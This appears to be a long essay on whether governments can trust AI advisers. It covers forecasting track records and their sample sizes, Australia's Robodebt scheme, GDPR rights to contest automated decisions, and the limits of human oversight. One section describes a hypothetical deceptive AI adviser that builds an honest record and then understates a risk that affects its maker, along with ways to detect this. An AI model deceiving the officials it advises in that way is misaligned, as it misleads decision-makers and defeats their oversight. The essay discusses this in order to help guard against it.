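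Combining bots helped up to a point. Metaculus found that in spring the best single bot scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and much larger teams did clearly worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. After the first few, each added bot is less accurate than the ones before it, and it does little to cancel their mistakes because AI systems' forecasting errors are correlated.

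Both tests mostly cover questions that resolve within weeks or months. They show that the best AI systems now forecast such events about as well as the best people.

### How many questions a record needs

Suppose two advisers answer the same questions, and for each question a ministry subtracts one adviser's Brier score from the other's. Let δ be the true average of these differences and s their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from question to question. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the ministry needs about

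n = (2.8 × s ÷ δ)²

questions. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. With s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the answer is 784.

A value of 0.1 for s is plausible, but s varies with the advisers and the questions. Dominus's results for superforecasters and market prices imply an s of about 0.065, which would reduce 784 to about 330.

| Difference in Brier score | Example from ForecastBench | Questions needed if s = 0.1 |
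|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Superforecasters and the public, October 2026 | about 50 |
| 0.02 | Superforecasters and GPT-4.5, October 2025 | about 200 |
| 0.01 | (none) | about 780 |
| 0.0006 | Superforecasters and the best AI, October 2026 | more than 200,000 |

A few dozen forecasting questions are often enough to reject a poor adviser, but no practical number is enough to rank the best ones. If a ministry pays more for the first-ranked adviser than for the third, the difference in rank is probably due to luck.

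Companies nevertheless advertise results from small samples. After the American midterm elections, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The comparison covers 16 races, but by the formula, detecting a difference of that size takes about 350. The races were not independent either, since a national swing towards one party affects all of them. The two sources favoured different candidates in only one race.

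Time is a bigger obstacle than money. An agency whose adviser makes 100 checkable forecasts a year would need almost eight years to reach 784, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model many times. Each new version needs its own record, because a model that is better at coding may be no better at forecasting. Public tests help because an AI system can answer hundreds of questions in a day, although the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. According to Metaculus, the best bots in late 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, so 784 forecasts would cost about $1,100.

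Developers often test a model on past events so they don't have to wait for new ones to resolve. Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on such tests, because the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a web page with a misleading date. Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work well. A forecast from an AI or human adviser is weak evidence of skill unless it was public before the event.

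### Rare disasters, distant outcomes and unfamiliar subjects

Even a long record can be poor evidence of how well an adviser judges the risks that matter most. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any given country and year. One adviser correctly says 1% and another says 0.1%. In 99 cases out of 100 nothing happens, and the second adviser gets a slightly better score. By the formula, a government would need about 3,800 such forecasts, with about 38 disasters among them, to show reliably that the second adviser was worse. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses penalizes understated risks more severely, but the government would still need about 2,100 forecasts.

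Forecasts of distant outcomes, even likely ones, can't be scored before the advice is needed. One substitute is to trust whoever has the better record on nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* tested this with 169 people who in 2022 had forecast the long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well. Their records therefore gave no reason to prefer one group's view of the distant risks to the other's. Even if one group had been more accurate over three years, it might not have been more accurate over fifty years.

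Skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, collective forecasts mostly matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A ministry should ask for scores by subject, even though this makes each sample smaller.

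People can also use this uncertainty as an excuse to reject forecasts they dislike. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a verified treaty to slow down AI, a goal to which his own movement had committed much money and effort. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview. He may be right, but an official who dislikes a forecast can always find something unusual about the question, so a ministry should decide which subjects a record covers before it sees the forecasts.

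### Advice that changes the outcome

Suppose an adviser gives a bank an 80% chance of failing within a month, and the government responds by lending the bank money, which saves it. The adviser's forecast receives a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better, while a complacent adviser who had said 10% receives 0.01. If savers instead read the forecast and withdraw their money, the adviser can get credit for predicting a failure that it helped to cause. An influential adviser can even improve its score by recommending policies that make its predictions come true.

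A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If an adviser estimates the chance that a bank will fail without government intervention, and the government then intervenes, nobody can score the estimate. The same is true of forecasts for every option that a decision-maker rejects. Suppose an adviser says that a port will create 4,000 jobs if it is built in the north and 9,000 if it is built in the south. If the ministry chooses the south, the forecast for the north can never be checked, although the choice depended equally on both.

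Conditional forecasts can also mislead even when they are accurate. As Alexander explains, the Democrats may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad under a Republican president. A forecaster could then correctly assign a higher probability to a bad economy the following year if the Democrats win, even though their victory would not cause it. A minister choosing a policy needs to know its effect, but scores on ordinary forecasting questions do not measure how well an adviser distinguishes causation from correlation.

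About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Governments can run a cruder test. A ministry with money to try a job-training scheme in 20 of 40 towns can choose the towns at random, ask the adviser beforehand to forecast unemployment with and without the scheme, and then compare both forecasts with the outcomes.

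A forecasting record cannot settle what a government ought to want. An adviser may correctly forecast that a dam will power a million homes and flood six villages, but its Brier score is not evidence that the dam is worth building. Officials may forget this if a system with an excellent record gives its forecasts and its recommendation in the same confident tone.

### An adviser that is accurate until it matters

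A captured or deceptive adviser could deliberately build an honest record. Suppose it answers 999 questions about trade, weather and elections as well as it can. On the thousandth, it says there is a 10% chance that its maker's new product will cause a serious accident, although it believes the chance is 30%. By the earlier formula, the lie adds (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 to the expected score for that question, and 0.00004 to the average for the whole record. That change would be too small to notice, and the good record would make the lie more persuasive.

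A public record still gives some protection, because other advisers can answer the same question. If four of them forecast about 30% and the maker's system forecasts 10%, a ministry can ask for the reasons before the event. This works best if the other advisers come from different makers and include people, since AI companies may share an interest in reassuring answers. The ministry can also keep a separate score for questions in which the maker has a stake, but there will usually be too few of them for a firm conclusion, so comparing forecasts as they are made is more useful against this kind of deception.

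### Writing questions and preventing gaming

Writing clear forecasting questions takes skill. To ask whether a reform will reduce hospital waiting times, someone has to choose the hospitals, measure, date and data source, and decide what happens if the health service changes its definitions. Even experienced organisations make mistakes. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament. In trials, Good Judgment found that AI systems wrote ambiguous criteria, assumed that nonexistent data was available, and missed the political context that would make a question useful. AI systems will probably get better at this, but for now people need to check the questions.

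A supplier that chooses its own questions could inflate its forecasting record by asking about events that are almost certain. Skipping hard questions could also inflate the record, which is why ForecastBench requires AI systems to answer nearly all the questions and counts a missing answer as 50%. A supplier could also enter many versions of its system and advertise only the best. If it enters 20 versions that are no better than their rivals, and luck affects each one independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly better at the 5% level. Registering each version in advance and publishing all the results would prevent this selective reporting.

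Some tricks depend on details of the scoring. Metaculus asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month and let forecasters spread their probability over a continuous range. Some bots put all of their probability on whole numbers, since Airbus cannot deliver half an aircraft. This raised their scores without showing any knowledge of Airbus, and people entering forecasts by hand could not easily do the same. Metaculus responded by changing the format of such questions. Any test that influences large contracts will need staff to look for tricks like this.

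### Secrecy and herding

A government cannot publish every forecast. Publishing a 40% chance that it will devalue its currency by a given date could start a rush to sell, and questions about a planned military operation would reveal the plan whatever the probabilities were. A ministry can partly solve this by sealing its forecasts, which means publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone can compute from the text, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code. When the matter is no longer sensitive, the ministry releases the text and outsiders check that it matches the fingerprint. The text should include random characters, because otherwise an outsider could guess the question and try every percentage from 0 to 100 until the code matched. The ministry must also eventually release all its sealed forecasts, or it could seal 10%, 50%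 and 90% for the same event and later release only the most accurate one.

Sealed forecasts protect secrets but prevent outsiders from challenging the advice when it is given. They should replace a public record only where disclosure would do real harm. A forecast about waiting times should be public even if it is embarrassing.

One drawback of openness is that advisers can see one another's forecasts and move towards them. This usually improves an individual adviser's score, because the consensus contains information, but it harms a ministry that wants a second opinion. If three advisers working separately would forecast 15%, 30% and 60%, their disagreement would give the minister a reason to investigate. If each first sees a market price of 35% and moves most of the way towards it, their forecasts will look like three independent confirmations.

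In a Financial Times test described by Good Judgment, an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the markets did, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Such a system would be little help when the market was wrong. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them, but the professionals could see one another's, and a bot could still look up a betting market elsewhere. Recording each adviser's answer before and after it sees the others' helps here too, provided the adviser gives its first answer before seeing any market price. An agency can then score both answers. The later one will usually be more accurate, while the earlier one shows whether the adviser has anything of its own to add.

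A probability alone is also hard to act on. de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change its likelihood. An adviser could publish a short explanation with each forecast, so that critics could dispute the reasoning before the outcome is known. Harford adds that people gain from working through a forecast themselves, and cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. A ministry could have its officials write down their own probabilities before they see the AI adviser's. This would take a few minutes per question, and after a year or two the ministry would also have a forecasting record for its own staff.

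## The right to contest an automated decision: Robodebt and European law

A forecasting record shows how often an adviser is right, but it is little help to someone who wants to contest a single wrong decision. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people appealed and won, yet the government kept making the same mistake for about three more years.

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010–11. The Department of Human Services designed it and started a pilot in 2015. The software compared two sets of figures and did a division, so it was not AI in the modern sense.

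### How correct figures produced false debts

The benefits an Australian can claim depend on their earnings each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year and treated the average as their actual income in every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this method assumes steady earnings, which many claimants don't have. Students are especially unlikely to have them because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

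Suppose that under simplified rules the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A student works full time for half the year and claims nothing, then studies for the other half, earns nothing and correctly receives the full benefit.

| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights of work | 13 fortnights of study |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
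| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | (no claim) | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The program would calculate a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200, although the student owes nothing. The tax office's figure and the student's reports are all correct, so the whole debt comes from the averaging.

To have such a debt cancelled, people had to produce payslips, which could be more than four years old when the scheme began. Someone who had lost them could not disprove the average. Normally whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that Terry Carney, who spent almost 40 years on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that recipients did not have to supply payslips to avoid a debt. But shifting the burden of proof to recipients made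 the scheme look cheap, since staff no longer had to establish each debt. The plans involved 866,857 possible overpayments and expected savings of $1.7 billion, according to the inquiry's overview, reproduced in the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

From July 2015 to November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) reports the responsible minister's figure of 433,000 victims, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000. The department collected over $750 million from 381,000 people, about $2,000 each. Several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them for false debts, according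 to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

### Why winning an appeal did not stop the scheme

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace a department's decision with its own. From 2016 the tribunal questioned the legal basis of averaging in a series of rulings, as the minister later told parliament in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department accepted the loss and continued to average other recipients' incomes.

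This made financial sense. If one recipient in a hundred had appealed and all had won, the department would have lost 1% of the money it was demanding and kept its claim to the rest.

The department could have appealed the rulings to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. Carney said that it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake, but it never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that not appealing shielded the government from the publicity that would have followed if people had known the content and number of the rulings.

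The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. That is about 33 decisions each. The staff had other work, but one officer could have read the rulings on averaging and sent round a summary. The manager also had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

Appeals correct a system only if their results reach it, but in Robodebt this was not enough. The department was a party to every one of these cases, so it received the results, yet the inquiry found that it "felt free to reject the reasoning". The rulings also needed to reach someone who had a duty to act on them, and outsiders who would notice if nobody did.

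### The court case and the Royal Commission

Legal aid lawyers in the state of Victoria took the argument to the Federal Court. Their first client was Madeleine Masterton, but the department cancelled her debt before the court could rule. They brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish that she owed anything.

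The tribunal had said much the same for three years. But the concession was public, and its reasoning applied to everyone with a similar debt, so continuing would have invited thousands of identical claims. That month the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. In 2020 it settled a class action for $1.2 billion (The New Daily, 2023) and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

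Masterton's case also shows that an agency can keep a legal question out of the courts by giving in to each person who is about to win. A legislature can prevent this by letting a court decide a question that affects many people even after the agency has settled with the claimant.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Commission also examined the lawyers, tribunal, ombudsman and information commissioner who might have stopped it. It recommended that the department identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that collectors generally wait while someone disputes a debt.

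The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations. These did not include an unnumbered 57th, which would have ended the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. Two years later, a welfare organisation complained in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that important reforms had still not been made.

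The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind. Governments interfere constantly and can't get every citizen's consent to each decision. In his view, their power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can contest it effectively. Officials must give reasons that people can dispute, and people need a channel for their objections and a suitable forum that will hear and respond to them. Robodebt's victims had a channel and a forum, but the responses dealt only with individual debts. By this test, even a program that calculated every debt correctly would lack legitimacy if nobody could question it.

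Pettit argues that elections can leave a minority at the mercy of the majority. Robodebt supports his point, since the government responsible for it won the May 2019 election while the scheme was still running. Voters can still remove a bad government, and the Labor Party did promise the inquiry before winning the 2022 election.

### Article 22 and the credit score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and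 contest the decision.

Most AI advice seems to escape this rule because a person formally makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly closed that gap in its first ruling on Article 22. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) discusses the case. A woman in Germany had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to disclose how it weighted the factors, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

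In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

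The same gap exists whenever an office follows advice it does not understand. A housing officer who nearly always accepts an AI adviser's recommendations is in the same position as the bank. The judgment does not specify how often a person must depart from the advice before the human decision counts as the real one, so an office could try to avoid the rule by having staff occasionally overrule the AI.

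In 2025 the CJEU ruled on how a company must explain an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help.

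An explanation of this kind would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt at once. Any student with a summer job could have disputed the statement "We divided your annual income evenly across the year." Such an explanation is harder to give for a language model, whose written reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. But an office can change one fact in the file, run the model again and report whether the recommendation changes, which gives the applicant something specific to dispute.

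If a company says a full explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. A national law cannot require that trade secrets always come first.

Governments have since moved to loosen Article 22. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but Parliament replaced the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The new rules apply if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations judging this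 must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Someone could therefore make an argument like the one about SCHUFA, but the CJEU's 2023 judgment does not bind British courts.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. This rewording matters because the CJEU read the current article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The proposal would also let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

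*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, distinguishes four types of right to contest, based on two features of the law. The law may spell out the steps, or set a general standard and leave the details to the institution. It may provide only a process, or also a substantive right against which someone can judge the result. Article 22 is mostly a general standard about process. It gives people the right to contest a decision but sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't say what would make the decision wrong.

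Australian welfare law was stronger on both counts. It had an established appeals procedure and rules for calculating income, so the tribunal could find that averaging broke those rules. More detailed law therefore helps the person who appeals, but it does not by itself make an agency apply the result to anyone else. Kaminski and Urban propose adding the individual right to regulation of whole systems, and Robodebt is a good argument for having both.

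### Advice that nobody can appeal against

Suppose an AI adviser tells a justice minister that closing 40 rural courts will not delay trials. The estimate is wrong, and thousands of people wait months longer for a hearing. None of them has received an individual decision they could contest. They cannot show that the closures caused their own delay, let alone that the advice caused the closures, and they may not know that the minister consulted an AI system. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act give them an appeal against the policy.

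The SCHUFA reasoning is still useful for a ministry that has adopted 97 of its adviser's last 100 recommendations. Such a ministry draws strongly on the advice, so outsiders have good reason to ask for the adviser's reasoning as well as the minister's. The acceptance rate alone proves little, since good advice also deserves to be accepted. Somebody has to review what the adviser told the minister, which requires a record of the advice.

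A request in Britain tested whether the public can get a record of a minister's conversations with an AI. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in an interview that he often used ChatGPT. His department refused a request for his full history (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Response*, 2025) because the account mixed private and official conversations, and separating them from the exported data would have exceeded the £600 cost limit, equal to 24 hours of work. It suggested a narrower request for plain text. In March, eight weeks after the first request, it released the official questions and answers.

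Most of Kyle's questions were harmless, such as which podcasts to appear on and how to explain antimatter. One was about policy. He asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT gave ten reasons without citing a source. It acknowledged that ready-made tools may not suit small firms, but all its suggested solutions were ways to increase adoption, including government subsidies and collaboration with technology companies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could gain from every one. This is not evidence of capture, because the question already implied that adoption was too slow and a human consultant might have given the same list. But outsiders could see the possible conflict of interest only because they had the text.

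Willison (2025) points out in *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* that readers cannot tell from the logs how far Kyle relied on ChatGPT's answers. A government spokesperson told The Independent (*Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*) that ChatGPT did not replace the advice Kyle received from officials. Checking that claim would also require the officials' papers.

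Later requests were less successful. The department refused to release the AI records of four other ministers, calling the request vexatious, a legal term that can cover an honest request if it is too burdensome. It also refused a request for all UK ministers' records because of the cost. On the day it published the first refusal, it published another reply saying that its other ministers had not used ChatGPT officially. The two answers may be consistent, because the refused request also covered other AI systems, but the public cannot check.

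There may also be no records to release. Thousands of civil servants used a government chatbot called Redbox, and departments said they kept no record of the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates access to public records in most of the UK, has since advised in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts and answers produced for work fall under FOI law if the authority holds them, and that staff should move them into official records. This advice creates no new requirements, according to the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests* (2026). A government that wants people to be able to contest AI advice therefore needs a separate duty to keep records of that advice.

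### Who could contest the advice instead

An audit body can examine decisions without waiting for a complaint. The Royal Commission recommended one with the power to examine automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use. Such a body could have found Robodebt's false debts quickly by checking a random sample of debts against payslips. Even if only a fifth of the debts had been false, a sample of 30 would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one. Appeals are a much poorer sample, because they come only from people who know they can appeal and manage to do it.

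Auditors also need the power to get honest answers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that several oversight agencies looked into Robodebt without stopping it. The Commission recommended a legal duty on departments to help the ombudsman and a log of communications between them. Policy advice is harder to audit than a debt calculation because there is often no record, such as a payslip, to check it against. An auditor can still check whether the minister saw the adviser's sources and uncertainty, and whether anyone tried a second adviser.

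Legislatures can set conditions before a policy begins. After Robodebt, the Commission recommended that new policy proposals include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law, so that ministers could not miss it. A parliament could similarly require that any AI advice on a bill be included with it, along with the question asked, the version of the model and the officials' response. But a governing party with a majority has little wish to impose a rule that could embarrass its own ministers.

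Courts are less dependent on the government, but they usually review whether a decision was lawful and reasoned, not whether it was right. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes ways to extend this review to the use of AI by American agencies, which have reported 3,611 such uses. Each agency would keep a dossier on any system it used in an official action, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would need a new public process. Judges would base their deference to an agency on whether it had audited its AI properly, rather than on its expertise.

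The second proposal would catch changes that ordinary review misses, since a supplier can alter a model without anyone in government making a decision. The third requires people to trust the agency's auditors instead of the agency, and those auditors can be as dependent on the companies as any other examiner. Caputo also hopes that AI will help judges and legislators question records too long for them to read. This could work as long as they do not rely on the agency's own model.

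### What contestation costs

Government that is open to review can be slow. Caputo gives the example of American regulators, who took three years to change one number in the limit for fine particles in the air, while processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. If an AI adviser is right, every month of delay postpones the benefit. A legislature can reserve the fullest review for policies that are hard to reverse and let others go ahead while they are being reviewed.

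The caseload is more manageable than it may appear. According to the ICO, officials say that requests written with AI are often long and repetitive, and these may explain why many authorities received more requests in 2025. But *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) records 20,592 requests to central government bodies in the first quarter of 2026, 10% fewer than a year earlier. Most of that fall came from the National Archives, while requests to the main departments rose by only about 2%. Departments and other bodies refused 2,196 requests on cost grounds, about 15% of those they could resolve. Keeping ministers' AI records separate from their private chats would avoid some of those refusals.

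Unequal use of the right to contest is harder to fix. Some Robodebt recipients could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department marked the files of vulnerable people to protect them, but these markers often lapsed. If an agency corrects its rules only after complaints, it will mostly correct the mistakes that affect people who are good at complaining. Legal aid helps. It would also help to require that when one person wins because of a fault in a shared method, the agency rechecks everyone else it applied that method to. Under such a rule, Carney's decision of March 2017 could have protected people who had never heard of the tribunal.

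Confidential advice also needs some protection. Ministers preparing a trade negotiation cannot publish what an adviser told them about their weakest demand. The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets offers a workable model. The government would show the advice to a judge or a small parliamentary committee, which would decide how much to release and when. Disclosure can also discourage useful questions. A minister who expects headlines about asking a chatbot to explain antimatter may stop asking, or use a private account whose records officials never recover. A disclosure rule could exclude requests for definitions and cover only advice on policies the government later adopts or rejects.

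## Decisions reserved for humans, and the ability to work without AI

An appeal can restore a benefit or reverse a loan refusal, but it comes too late for an irreversible decision. Governments have begun to promise that a human will make some of these decisions, most clearly for nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The White House told reporters that the United States and China had never said this before, according to remarks archived by the American Presidency Project.

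Neither Biden nor Xi gave up much by promising that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as saying that nobody feared either country was about to hand control to AI. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reported that it was unclear whether any talks would follow. The promise takes up one sentence in the White House's account, which does not define human control or provide a way to check it. The promise also does not cover the AI systems that might detect a missile, estimate its target or recommend a response.

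Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to an alarm from an AI warning system. The system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000, false alarms are ten times as common as real ones, so an alarm means only a 9% chance that missiles are coming. A president who has heard that the system is right on 99.99% of days may think an attack is almost certain. A human would still make the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but would base it on a mistaken estimate of the risk.

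A ban on AI in nuclear warning would not be clearly better, because AI might also help officers recognise a false alarm, and countries could not easily check the software inside each other's secret systems.

### The EU's oversight duty and Britain's call for human control

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, welfare and border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other bodily feature,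 at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for the police and for migration, border and asylum authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An AI adviser that helps a cabinet decide where to build a port may never have to comply, because Annex III does not list general policy advice.

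On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand, calling for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. He wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. One is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A treaty can give people the power to step in but not the ability to tell when something is going wrong.

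### The formal right to decide and the effective one

If the rules say that nothing happens without a person's approval, that person has a formal right to decide. This right is effective only if the person also has enough time, information that did not come from the AI, the competence to judge it, and the freedom to refuse without punishment.

A benefits officer who handles 80 cases in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which is enough to read the AI's summary but not the full case file. Having an hour for each case would not help if the summary were the only document available, or if the officer had never learned to assess a claim without it.

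*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how Chinese emperors kept the right to decide while the power to govern passed to the people who handled their documents. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who began as messengers gained the authority to prioritise some reports over others, and so influenced which problems the emperor treated as urgent. Niu argues that software which finds, ranks and summarises documents for an official can gain similar power. This can happen without the software seeking power, because approving a polished draft takes far less work than going back to the records.

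Niu also gives an example about the freedom to refuse. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later had charges brought against the officials who had called it a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Modern penalties are milder but can have a similar effect. An official can blame the AI after following bad advice but has to explain the mistake alone after overriding good advice, so even one with serious doubts may find it safer to approve what the AI recommends.

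A stop button has the same limits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked button that would have stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A person appointed to oversee an AI system has a clearer duty to act than those passengers did, but will often find the danger much harder to recognise.

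### How well people oversee AI

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world and concluded that most of the evidence was against them. People tended to accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. London police who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score.

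Training people and explicitly telling them to check the system did not reduce automation bias much. Explanations sometimes made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies heavily on overseers understanding the system and knowing about automation bias. Seven of the 41 policies demanded "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

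Green also objects that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable. An agency can buy a faulty program, appoint a junior official to approve its output, and blame the official when something goes wrong. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it should justify the use in writing, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. This would be slow, but it would put the burden of proof on the leaders who choose the system.

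Some evidence is more favourable. Green mentions a Pennsylvania county where child welfare staff overrode many of a program's errors. Most of his evidence also comes from older systems that produced a score or an alert, whereas an official can question a language model about its reasons. The model's answers may be just as persuasive, though, when the official is mistaken.

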